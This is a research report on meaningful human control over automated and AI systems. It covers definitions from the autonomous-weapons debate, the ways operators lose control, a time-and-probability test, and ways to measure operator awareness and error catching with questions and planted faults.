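# Detecting and forecasting the loss of meaningful human control in operators and teams

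## What meaningful human control is and how people lose it

Meaningful human control is people's ability to make informed choices in time to influence a system and so bring about or prevent an effect. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers have since applied it to cars, surgical robots, hiring software and AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act over many steps with little supervision. Its opposite is nominal control, which is formal authority over a system, whether or not the person could use it to change the outcome. An operator is the person who supervises, approves or can override what a system does. Operators may pass from meaningful to nominal control without they themselves or anyone else noticing.

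A car is driving itself on a motorway when the traffic becomes too difficult for its software, and it hands full control to the driver without notice. The driver has a wheel, brakes and the right to use them, but no time to work out what is going on. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, describe a handover of this kind and conclude that the human "never was in control". The designers had left too little time and awareness of the situation for anybody to intervene, and the driver is blamed for their mistake.

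### Origins and definitions

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, put meaningful human control at the centre of the debate on autonomous weapons. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) dates the term to the group's work in 2013. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini) points out that earlier documents on autonomous weapons had already mentioned human control. But Article 36 argued in a series of papers that international law should require meaningful human control over each individual attack. The phrase spread quickly. Denmark declared that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control, and by November 2015 nine states had called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons.

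States agree on the term "meaningful human control" far more than on what it means. Those in the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons agree that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but on little else. They regularly invoke meaningful human control, according to Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, while critics call it vague and impractical. Some of the vagueness was deliberate. Roff and Article 36's Moyes treated "meaningful" mainly as a sign that negotiators still had to define the concept together. That approach is reasonable in a negotiation, but it doesn't help an engineer decide whether a particular drone meets the standard.

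Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply the missing theory of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, since someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is in the loop but controls very little. Even a person whose deliberate actions affect the outcome may lack control if they cannot respond properly under the circumstances or do not understand what the system can do. The theory draws on guidance control, an idea from the philosophy of free will according to which people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend that process beyond a single mind to include machines and other people, and propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking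 and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The test is how the system would behave if those reasons or facts were different. Suppose a commander relies on a system to find out whether children are present at a target. The system tracks their presence if it would report children when they were there and not when they were absent. It must also track the commander's reasons, so that its behaviour would change if they did. Good results alone do not establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very well, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and so would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

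A system can also track the reasons that concern the next action but miss those that concern plans and values. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) takes up this distinction, calling the first kind proximal and the second distal. For example, a self-driving car may respond flawlessly to every reason to slow, merge or yield and still fail to follow the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

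Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is morally responsible for its effects. The idea generalises from drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Similarly, a pilot who finds that the cockpit automation leaves no way to avoid a collision may be responsible for not having checked it beforehand. If the pilot had no reason to suspect a fault, responsibility may trace back to the system's designers.

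The theory was built to assign responsibility, which limits its use for detecting loss of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to be those of designers or legislators rather than the operator's, and the tracing condition requires only one person who understands the system. Both conditions could therefore hold while the operator on duty is asleep. People may also disagree about whose reasons are relevant, and measurement will not resolve that disagreement.

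A narrower definition came from HFM-322, a workshop that NATO's science organisation held in Berlin in 2021. Under this definition, people have meaningful human control when they can make informed choices, in sufficient time, to influence an AI-based system and so bring about an effect they want or prevent one they do not. This requires knowledge, time and a means of influence, and a researcher could at least try to measure each. The definition does not guarantee that the choices are good ones. Neither does Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, under which a system can be under meaningful human control and pursue bad goals.

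NATO's science organisation released a follow-up report on meaningful human control on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The report shows broad agreement that such control is necessary but differing views on what it involves in practice, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*.

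### Control beforehand and control in the moment

These definitions do not require the person to be doing anything at the time. Van Diggelen and colleagues separate prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise as it arises. Prior control leaves people time to think, but they have to guess what the situation will be. In real time they can know the facts, if somebody communicates them, but often have no time to consider them. A guided torpedo makes no moral decision when it hits its target, because the crew made that decision at launch. It is harder to say the same of a naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain ship, and harder still of an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues draw no sharp line between these cases and leave the judgement to experts.

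Control may also belong to several people at once. Military decisions pass from politicians to planners to the soldiers who carry them out, and each command refines or redirects an earlier one. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* gives an invented example. A drone predicts that a vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and requests authority to strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. The drone fires anyway, and six noncombatants die. The article objects that the public discussion afterwards is only about the operator. Whoever had earlier allowed the drone to fire without an answer made the more important choice.

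AI agents shift more of the work to that earlier stage. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approved every message, she might as well write them herself, and if she reviewed only overall patterns, she would miss breaches of confidence that matter to her. They propose that she specify rules and values beforehand, along with the conditions under which the agent must come back to her, then inspect the results and revise. Their argument is philosophical and not based on a trial with users. They also discuss the objection that this approach could produce an illusion of control.

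A supervisor who doesn't intervene has therefore not necessarily lost control. If they have set sensible limits and the system stays within them, they have nothing to correct. But a supervisor who stopped following what the system was doing an hour ago looks much the same from outside, so detecting a loss of control requires finding out whether the person *could* have intervened.

In this report, loss of human control means that the people formally in charge can no longer notice, judge and correct a problem in time. Writers on AI safety often use "loss of control" for something larger, in which an AI system escapes human direction altogether and nobody can stop it. The smaller loss can happen without the larger one, as when a driver dozes off and loses control of a lane-keeping system that any mechanic could switch off. The larger loss would involve the smaller, since operators cannot stop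 a system that nobody can stop, but the methods for detecting a distracted supervisor would not detect a machine that resists correction.

### Routes to loss

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long known several ways operators lose meaningful control. The philosophical and design papers on meaningful human control mostly borrow these from that research without testing them again. These papers describe operators who lack something that control requires, such as attention, understanding, time or skill.

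An operator is out of the loop when they no longer follow what the automation is doing and are slow to take over. Because the machine does the work, the operator stops updating their mental picture of it and has to rebuild that picture when something goes wrong. They can lose situation awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next) within minutes, and they lose skill more slowly, through lack of practice. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, observe that a driver may keep final authority over a fully autonomous car but lack the awareness or skill to exert it.

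Operators can become complacent even when everything they need is on the screen. When a system is nearly always right, people come to see checking as a waste of effort and do less of it. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* says that humans are lazy and tend to accept what an automated system offers them, and that the way a system presents information can bias them further. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who formally makes the final hiring decisions but merely signs off on the software's recommendations.

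Vigilance falls even in people who are trying to pay attention, which is one reason telling operators to concentrate harder is a poor safeguard. Baum and colleagues note from earlier work that monitoring is the hardest supervisory task to do well for long, as attention drifts, anomalies become familiar, and vigilance erodes. Rare failures presumably make this worse, because the operator may watch for hours and find nothing wrong.

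Operators can also lose control through overload, when they have too much to follow or too little time to judge it. Van Diggelen and colleagues list reasons why armed forces want autonomous systems, including a tempo too fast for remote control and more machines than there are people to steer them. A human supervisor will struggle under the same conditions. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes the general point that adding a human guarantees little when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities. How many machines one person can manage depends partly on neglect tolerance, which is how long that person can leave a machine unattended before its expected performance falls below an agreed limit.

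Finally, an operator may see and understand the problem but be unable to act on it. The software may offer no override, the operator may need a superior's permission, or the organisation may punish people who slow things down. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. Making an employee answer for a system's errors when they do not feel free to object to them breaks this rule. This kind of loss of control is hard to detect with sensors, since the employee may be alert, well informed and looking straight at the fault.

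### Looking for absence

Participants at the Berlin workshop suggested that knowing when control is absent may be more useful than certifying that it is present, especially if someone could forecast the absence. Absence should be easier to establish, because certifying control requires showing that the operator had the knowledge, time, means and freedom to act, while one missing element is enough to show that control is absent. In practice this advantage is smaller, because the evidence that an element is missing is itself uncertain. A driver who glances away for a second may still be aware of the traffic, and an operator who seems idle may have planned well.

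Christopher Miller, a human-factors researcher, wrote that a usable concept of meaningful human control would need a definition, a test, a process, and metrics that measure control by degree rather than as present or absent. He thought that only the definition was largely in place. The definition may be less settled than he thought, given the disagreements over practice that NATO's later report records, but his assessment of the other three seems right.

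The law already requires human oversight of some AI systems, even though there is no test yet for meaningful control. Baum and colleagues describe Article 14 of the EU AI Act as a central safeguard for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes recruitment software. It requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, interpret that output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Each of these abilities roughly corresponds to a way people lose control and helps guard against it. The article gives no figure for how often an overseer may miss a fault or how quickly they must react.

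The duty does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already subject to EU safety law (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

A system that warns of lost control would start from indicators, which are measurable signs that control is present or failing, such as where a driver is looking or whether a reviewer catches a deliberately planted fault. A detector, which may be a simple rule or a statistical model, would use these indicators to estimate whether the person could still notice, judge and correct a problem. A forecast would extend that estimate seconds ahead, or months ahead if the concern is fading skill. The system would then have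 to get the result to somebody who can act on it, through an alarm or perhaps a control status display that shows people how much control they still have. Lead time is the interval between the warning and the last moment at which it could help. An alarm that sounds five seconds before a crash is too late for a driver who needs ten seconds to take over, even if the detector is accurate.

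## Turning the definition into a condition that can be tested

Before a detector can identify loss of control, its designers have to state exactly what the operator should be able to do, and how quickly. The definition from NATO's Berlin workshop includes the right elements (informed choices, sufficient time, and influence over the system) but doesn't quantify any of them, though time would be the easiest to quantify.

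### The time test

To prevent an effect, an operator has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. The system then has to respond. Control requires all of this to fit into the time available:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time for the system to respond ≤ time available

In an invented case, an AI agent submits a payment to the wrong account, and the bank releases the money 60 seconds later. The supervisor takes 20 seconds to notice, 25 to understand what has happened, 10 to decide to recall the payment and 5 to press the button. These steps take 60 seconds, and the recall needs another 15 to reach the bank, so it arrives after the money has gone. The supervisor had a recall button and used it correctly, but had only nominal control over the payment.

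The window for intervening opens when the fault occurs, which may be well before any sign of it reaches the screen. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that these signs may be hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems. If the payment agent's log updates only every 30 seconds, the supervisor may lose half the window before there is anything to see, however vigilant they are.

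Overseers also need to detect slow-emerging problems in time to correct them. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers watch aggregate data over days or weeks. Hiring software that disfavours one group of applicants may look reasonable in every individual case. If the pattern takes two months of data to emerge and the hiring round lasts six weeks, the overseers will find it only after all the offers have been made.

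Designers can make the test easier to pass. If the payment agent had a pause button, the supervisor could stop it first and work out the problem afterwards. Only noticing the problem, pressing the button and the system's response would then have to fit into the minute. This works only where stopping is safe. A car in the fast lane of a motorway can't safely stop while its driver works out what is wrong.

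Failing the time test is strong evidence of lost control. If even the fastest operators need longer than the system allows, they have no control over that kind of problem, and this can be known before an accident. Passing the test is much weaker evidence of control, because an operator with plenty of time may still be looking elsewhere or misread what they see. Response times also vary, so an operator who needs 50 seconds on average will usually meet a 60-second deadline but sometimes miss it. A useful condition therefore has to include how often the operator would respond in time.

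### From time to probability

One can therefore express control at a given moment as the chance that, if a problem arose now, the operator would notice it, judge it correctly and correct it in time. That chance is the product of three factors:

P(notices) × P(judges correctly, if they notice) × P(corrects in time, if they notice and judge correctly)

Suppose an operator would notice 90% of problems, judge 80% of those correctly, and correct 95% of the correctly judged ones in time. The chance that the operator corrects a given problem in time is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. If a heavy workload cuts the share of problems noticed to 50%, that chance falls to 0.38. These numbers are invented, and the formula is an illustration, not an established metric of meaningful human control.

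Because the factors multiply, the result can never exceed the lowest of them. Reducing the overloaded operator's workload would raise the figure more than training them to judge every problem perfectly, which would raise it only from 0.38 to 0.475.

Each factor is conditional on the one before, which makes them hard to measure separately. The figure of 0.38 is based on the assumption that workload affects only noticing. An overloaded operator probably also notices later, which leaves less time for a correction, so the true figure may be lower. But an overloaded operator might also notice only the most obvious problems, which are the easiest to judge, and this would raise the second factor. A researcher who measured noticing in a busy control room and judgement in a quiet classroom, then multiplied the two, could get a result that is too high or too low.

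The formula also doesn't define "a problem". Suppose 90% of faults are routine, and an operator corrects 75% of those but only 8% of the rest, which are dangerous. The overall score is again 0.68, which would reassure an employer who saw only that number. A testable condition has to specify which kinds of problem it covers, and the dangerous ones probably need a separate score. If a supervisor has set sensible limits beforehand, the problems that matter are the ones those limits don't catch.

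The formula also doesn't penalise an operator who stops the system every few minutes for no good reason. That operator would prevent a lot of harm, but hardly through informed choices. The most demanding standard that Gaube and colleagues describe requires the overseer to intervene on errors and leave correct outputs alone, well enough that the human and the AI together do better than either would alone. Testing for that requires measuring the operator's false alarm rate as well as their miss rate.

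### How much control is enough

Whether 0.68 is high enough depends on the consequences of a miss and on why a person is involved. An operator at that level who faced 20 problems in a year would leave about six uncorrected. That may be tolerable if each problem is a misrouted parcel, but not if each is an attack on the wrong vehicle. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper that draws on four years of work by a NATO research group, notes that the reasons for involving people in military AI vary with the system and its use. They include performance, resilience, safety, legality and ethical commitments. A miss rate that is acceptable when the operator's role is to improve performance may be too high when the role is to keep the system within the law.

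Any cut-off between control and loss of control is therefore a value judgement about how much harm to accept. The people exposed to the harm may well want a higher threshold than those who pay the operators' wages. Whoever decides should do so before the results come in, because an organisation that has just measured 0.68 will be tempted to conclude that 0.65 was all it needed. (The point at which an alarm should sound is a separate choice, since it also depends on the cost of false alarms.)

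Some parts of control do not belong in the product at all and need a plain yes or no:

- Authority: does the operator have both permission and a working means to stop or reverse the system?
- Responsibility: has someone told the operator that catching these problems is their job, and does the job match what they are able and allowed to do?
- Freedom to refuse: can the operator object, or stop the system, without fear of punishment?

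If we instead set the last factor to zero for any operator without permission to act, averaging over a whole department would hide those zeros among the scores of colleagues who do have permission. Responsibility is not a probability, since who has to answer for a crash does not affect how well the brakes work. A test may also fail to show whether an employee is free to refuse, because someone who confidently overrides the software in a test may not do so at work, where a manager counts the cases she clears. Gaube and colleagues list willingness alongside authority and skill among the things an overseer needs to intervene, and warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

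Asking these questions can reveal faults that no measurement of an individual would. Gaube and colleagues developed a template for documenting who oversees a system and how, and tried it on a hiring case. Writing down the roles and decision thresholds showed that the organisation had formally designated two overseers, which risked diffusing responsibility between them. Even if both were alert and competent, each might have left a problem to the other.

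A "yes" based only on written policy is still weak evidence, particularly about whether people are free to refuse. A policy that lets anyone halt the system is little evidence of that freedom if the last person to halt it lost their bonus.

### Published ways of making control testable

Several research groups have tried to turn meaningful human control, or the closely related idea of effective oversight, into something an organisation can check. Gaube and colleagues come closest to the formula above, with a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. They treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer picks up cues, such as an output that breaks a rule of the field, and accumulates evidence until it justifies stepping in.

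Signal detection theory separates two reasons why an observer misses problems. The observer may be unable to tell a problem from normal operation, or may be able to but demand too much evidence before acting. These need different remedies. If software that flags bleeding in head scans misses a bleed, and the radiologist using it can't see the bleed either, a clearer image or more training might help. Better images won't help a radiologist who sees the bleed but defers to the software.

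Gaube and colleagues set out preconditions for monitoring and for the intervention that follows, and these correspond fairly well to the three factors.

| Factor | Preconditions in Gaube and colleagues | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the problem | Information availability; information detection | Cues arrive late, the interface buries them, or attention lapses |
| Judges it correctly | Information interpretation | Prior beliefs or fear of a costly mistake distort the judgement |
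| Corrects it in time | Oversight capability; intervention feasibility | The overseer lacks permission, skill or willingness, or the remedy takes too much effort or money |

They attach no numbers to these preconditions. They applied the template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics to see whether it was feasible and useful for documenting oversight. They did not measure whether any overseer noticed, judged or corrected a problem.

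Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties of a system under meaningful human control. The system should have an explicit domain of morally loaded situations in which it *ought* to operate, which may be narrower than the domain in which it can. People and AI agents should have compatible representations of the situation. A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority. The AI's actions should be explicitly linked to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

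The moral domain helps fill the gap the formula leaves, because a system operating outside it has a problem the operator should catch. An assessor could check documents to see whether anyone has defined that domain. Compatible representations are harder to check, since the assessor would have to find out what the operator believes the system is doing.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' own hiring scenario shows why that matters. Software scores candidates on their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice, then lists everyone who scores above the employer's threshold. Nobody explains to the employer how the software computed the scores. A manager with full authority and unlimited time would pass the time test but could only guess whether a particular score was wrong.

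Calvert derives nine principles for putting meaningful human control into practice, based on research into weapons, automated driving and healthcare, and on related ideas such as certification and contestable AI. They include tracking and tracing, a clear division of work between human and machine, and redundancy, such as a remote supervisor who can step in when the person on site fails. Others concern people beyond the operator, such as designers and regulators, who shape the system over longer periods.

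An analyst who follows Calvert's process first identifies the sub-systems, then the people who can control the technology directly and those who influence it from a distance. The analyst then establishes the chain of control and examines how the system responds to human reasons. The resulting diagram of who can influence what would help the designer of a detector decide whom to monitor, but it doesn't show whether those people have control at a particular moment. Calvert acknowledges that how the technology itself comes to respond to human reasons is mostly outside the paper's scope.

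Calvert's assumption that users become better able to exert control as they gain knowledge through experience also looks doubtful for supervisors. It is plausible for people who actively operate a machine, but people who mostly watch one may lose skill through lack of practice, so a year on the job could reduce their control.

In earlier work on automated vehicles, Calvert and colleagues used a cascade model to score how far each person involved with the vehicle can exert meaningful control. However, the model evaluates the tracing condition, which need not involve the operator on duty. Kwik's framework for autonomous weapons, *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, concentrates on the operator. Calvert finds it striking that the framework includes no one else, since many other people can influence a weapon in practice.

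Van Diggelen and colleagues offer methods for analysis, design and evaluation, according to van Diggelen's summary of the paper. But they leave it to experts to judge which machine behaviours involve a moral decision, so two panels could evaluate the same system differently. Two years after their paper, *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control* (2025) says it is still unclear how to turn the concept into verifiable requirements. It argues that researchers have relied too little on human factors and cognitive engineering, which already have suitable theories and methods.

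*Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (December 2025), NATO's follow-up to the Berlin workshop, presents the findings of HFM-330, a research group of the alliance's Science and Technology Organization. It describes control along three dimensions: whether people exercise it beforehand or in real time, whether one person or several hold it, and whether they influence the system directly or indirectly. According to Nordic Defence Sector, the group maintains that meaningful human control is part of a complex socio-technical system rather than a simple attribute. If that is right, no single measurement could certify that people have meaningful control.

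HFM-330 also uses a "bowtie" model, a map of the wider system in which people exercise control. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) extends the subject from humans and their AI-based systems to society and the environment around them. This map can reveal causes that a study of the operator would miss, such as a budget decision that left one person supervising twice as many machines. But the more a model includes, the harder it is to say which measurement would show that control had been lost.

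These frameworks agree on a good deal, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the groups that wrote them overlap. Cavalcante Siebert and van Diggelen are both co-authors of the bowtie chapter, and Baum, who led the work on anticipatory oversight of AI agents, also contributed to Gaube and colleagues' framework. Calvert, Gaube and colleagues, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues all reason from earlier literature and expert discussion, and none of the three measured operators' attention, understanding, time or skill.

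### The problem that did not arise

The condition is counterfactual however carefully it is worded. It concerns what the operator would do if a problem arose now, and most of the time no problem arises.

When problems are rare, a long record of shifts with no uncorrected problem is weak evidence that a supervisor would correct one. Suppose two supervisors oversee an AI system that goes wrong once in every 10,000 actions. One would correct 95% of its problems, and the other only 38%. After 1,000 actions, the better supervisor has a 99.5% chance of a record with no uncorrected problem, and the worse one has a 94% chance. An inspector who picked one of the two at random and found a clean record could be only about 51% confident that it belonged to the better supervisor.

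Even when something goes wrong, a good outcome does not prove that the operator had control. The fault may have been harmless, another safeguard may have caught it, or the system may have recovered on its own while the operator wasn't watching. A bad outcome does not prove a lack of control either, since even the better supervisor fails to correct one problem in twenty. The tracking condition has the same problem, since an image classifier can label a wolf correctly only because there is snow behind it.

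Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That is a sensible aim, but measuring the reduction requires comparing the system's results with and without its overseer. Few hospitals would agree to remove oversight from half their wards to make that comparison.

Parts of the condition can be checked before a problem occurs. An engineer can calculate whether the time available is too short for any human to respond, and an auditor can check whether the operator has permission to stop the system. The operator's ability to notice and judge a problem stays hidden until one occurs, and it can deteriorate within minutes.

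Tests can create the missing cases. An examiner can stage a failure in a simulator, interrupt the operator to ask what the system is doing, or plant an error in ordinary work and see whether the operator catches it. The examiner can then record a real response instead of relying on a hypothetical one, but only for the faults the examiner thought of and only at the moment of the test. Operators who have just caught a planted error may also watch more closely for the next hour, so the test may briefly improve what it measures. Between tests, a detector has to rely on indirect indicators such as gaze or response times, and its designers need the test results to find out whether those indicators reflect meaningful control.

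## Testing control with questions and planted errors

Asking operators what is going on measures their understanding. Planted, or seeded, errors test whether they notice a problem, judge it correctly and, in some designs, fix it in time.

### Asking the operator

Asking operators how aware they feel is easy but reveals little about how aware they are. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, reports that in most studies people's ratings of their own awareness did not correlate significantly with their answers to factual questions. Self-ratings may mainly reflect confidence. Researchers therefore prefer questions with right answers.

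The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The examiner freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, hides the displays, and asks what the operator has perceived, what it means and what will happen next. An air traffic controller might have to say which of two aircraft is lower, and whether two others will come into conflict. The examiner then compares the answers with those of experts who know the whole situation. The questioning can be lengthy, as in *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, a flight simulator study in which participants answered 38 questions over six freezes of up to five minutes each.

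In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the displays stay on and the work continues while an examiner asks one question at a time and times each answer. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, telephoned air traffic controllers with questions as the controllers directed simulated traffic. The controllers took almost 10 seconds to pick up and about 4 more to answer. SPAM is based on the idea that controllers need not remember an aircraft's call sign if they know where to find it. That seems right for meaningful control too. A supervisor who can look up in four seconds which account an AI agent is about to pay may still be able to stop the payment, although they would lose marks on SAGAT for not remembering the account.

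Critics of SAGAT object that it tests memory and that stopping the work changes what the operator is thinking about. *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, a guide to the method, quotes Sarter and Woods's warning that a halt is "likely to disturb the very phenomena the investigator wishes to observe". *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021), which used 243 studies, found that SAGAT did not rely too heavily on memory and that SPAM was more disruptive. SPAM's questions harmed performance or raised workload in six of the 15 studies that checked, while none of 11 studies found either effect from SAGAT. But Moens and colleagues note that other reviews found SAGAT intrusive. SPAM also lets operators postpone an answer until they have a quiet moment, so it may miss the busy moments when they are most likely to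 have lost track.

Endsley also compared the methods' sensitivity, meaning how often they detected a difference in awareness where theory predicted one, for example between a better and a worse display. SAGAT scored 94% and SPAM 64%. Endsley invented SAGAT, and the 94% covers only the 64 studies that used it as intended. Across all 152 studies, SAGAT scored 85.5%, still well ahead of SPAM. A method scores higher on this measure when its results agree with the researchers' predictions, some of which may have been wrong.

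Detecting loss of control depends more on whether people who answer well also perform well. Endsley found the two methods equally predictive, but she probably overstated how predictive they are. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) point out in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that she gave a paper the full score for predictiveness if even one of its correlations was significant, and left non-significant correlations out of her averages. Her averages come to about 0.46, but Bakdash and colleagues got 0.29 when they included all 241 correlations from 38 of the papers. Squaring these figures suggests that awareness scores account for about 8% of the variation in performance, rather than 21%. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate positive link. The choice of method may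 matter more than Endsley's result suggests, since *Does situation awareness add to the validity of cognitive tests?* found that only awareness scores from SPAM improved predictions of controllers' performance.

An examiner who asks only about the present could give the best scores to people who are falling behind. Durso and colleagues gave their controllers SAGAT questions about both the present and the future. Those who did well only on the questions about the present left an average of 24 control actions undone at the end of the session, compared with 8 for those who did well only on the questions about the future. These groups had just four and two members, so the size of the gap means little.

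An operator who answers every question correctly may still lack meaningful control. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of a US National Academies report, lists five conditions for meaningful control from NATO work. Questions can test only two of them: understanding the situation and being able to predict what the system will do.

### Planting faults

Durso and colleagues also planted errors so they could check whether controllers who answered questions well caught more errors. Their participants were 12 instructors with an average of almost 19 years in air traffic control. People playing pilots followed a script of mistakes, such as repeating an instruction incorrectly or flying at a different altitude from the one they reported. Each half-hour session included four scored errors. Controllers working alone noticed 50% of them, and controllers working with a colleague noticed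 54%.

Neither SAGAT nor SPAM scores predicted how many errors a controller caught when working alone. Four errors per person are too few to tell whether understanding a situation and noticing a fault are separate abilities. If all 12 controllers had the same 50% chance of noticing each error, about seven in eight would still catch one, two or three of the four by luck. The actual scores ranged from one to three, so the controllers may have differed too little in ability for the questions to predict their scores.

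Airports plant faults routinely and in much larger numbers. Real bombs are so rare in baggage that a screener could work for years without anyone learning whether they would notice one. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they see a threat. Messages then show them whether they caught a planted image, missed one, or raised an alarm where the system had planted nothing (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

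*How realistic is threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require threat image projection and that airports also use it to identify screeners who detect too few threats. With enough planted images, the records can show attention fading within a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which the share of threats detected dropped by 2% after ten minutes of heavy workload and then fell increasingly fast. Threat image projection tests whether screeners notice and judge a threat within a time limit, but not whether anyone would stop the passenger.

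Screeners search the images themselves, whereas the supervisor of an automated system watches a machine that is usually right. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this kind of supervision with volunteers in a simple flight simulator, who steered, managed fuel and monitored an automated system that corrected engine faults. When the system failed to correct a fault, the volunteer had to step in. For some volunteers, the system corrected a constant share of faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose system had constant reliability were catching far fewer of its failures than those whose system varied.

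The difference disappeared when volunteers only had to monitor, and they caught failures well. The problem therefore seems to have been how they divided their attention, which suggests that an examiner should plant errors while operators do their usual mix of work. A reviewer who has only outputs to check may do much better than the same reviewer would during normal work. Even the more reliable automation in these experiments failed one time in eight, so the results may understate how inattentive people become when failures are rare.

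### Planted errors in AI output

Researchers have recently begun planting errors in AI output that people review. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system in which three AI agents rate teaching videos. Education experts said how far they agreed with its outputs, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They caught larger errors more often, finding 29% of those that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four.

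These figures depend partly on what counts as a catch. The study counted an agreement score of 2 or lower, and the average score for planted errors was 2.73, so the experts may have had mild doubts about many of the errors they missed. A higher cut-off would have raised both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. The experts had some ability to tell correct outputs from planted errors. Given one of each, they would agree less with the error about 77% of the time.

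*Bias in the Loop* (2025) gave people tables of emissions data that an AI system had already labelled, sometimes wrongly, and asked them to correct the labels. This tests whether people fix errors as well as notice them. People who liked AI more left more errors in place. Sceptics corrected more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also changed more correct labels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 2,784 participants, and adds that they were less likely to correct a mistake when it took extra effort. *Bias in the Loop* calls this tendency weak. Still, a reviewer who has to fill in a form to reject an output may let more errors through than one who only has to click.

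People may resist wrong advice better if they have already formed their own judgement. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification, received AI advice and could then change their answer. They switched to follow incorrect advice at a rate of 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the AI's might therefore help, though it would also use up much of the time the AI was meant to save. The study did not test whether people noticed what the AI had left out.

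Results also depend on who takes the test. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence that people relied too much on automation and four without. Those four had all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Many of the other nine had used crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the outcome. Results from crowd workers may therefore overstate how often professionals rely too much on automation. But the expert reviewers in *EduPanel* still missed more than half of the planted errors.

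### How many planted errors are enough

How much a clean record proves depends on how many errors it covers. If an operator misses a share *p* of errors, the chance that they catch *n* seeded errors in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. An operator who catches 60 seeded errors out of 60 could still be missing up to 5% of errors. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 catches without a miss. A single miss in 60 raises the bound from 5% to nearly 8%.

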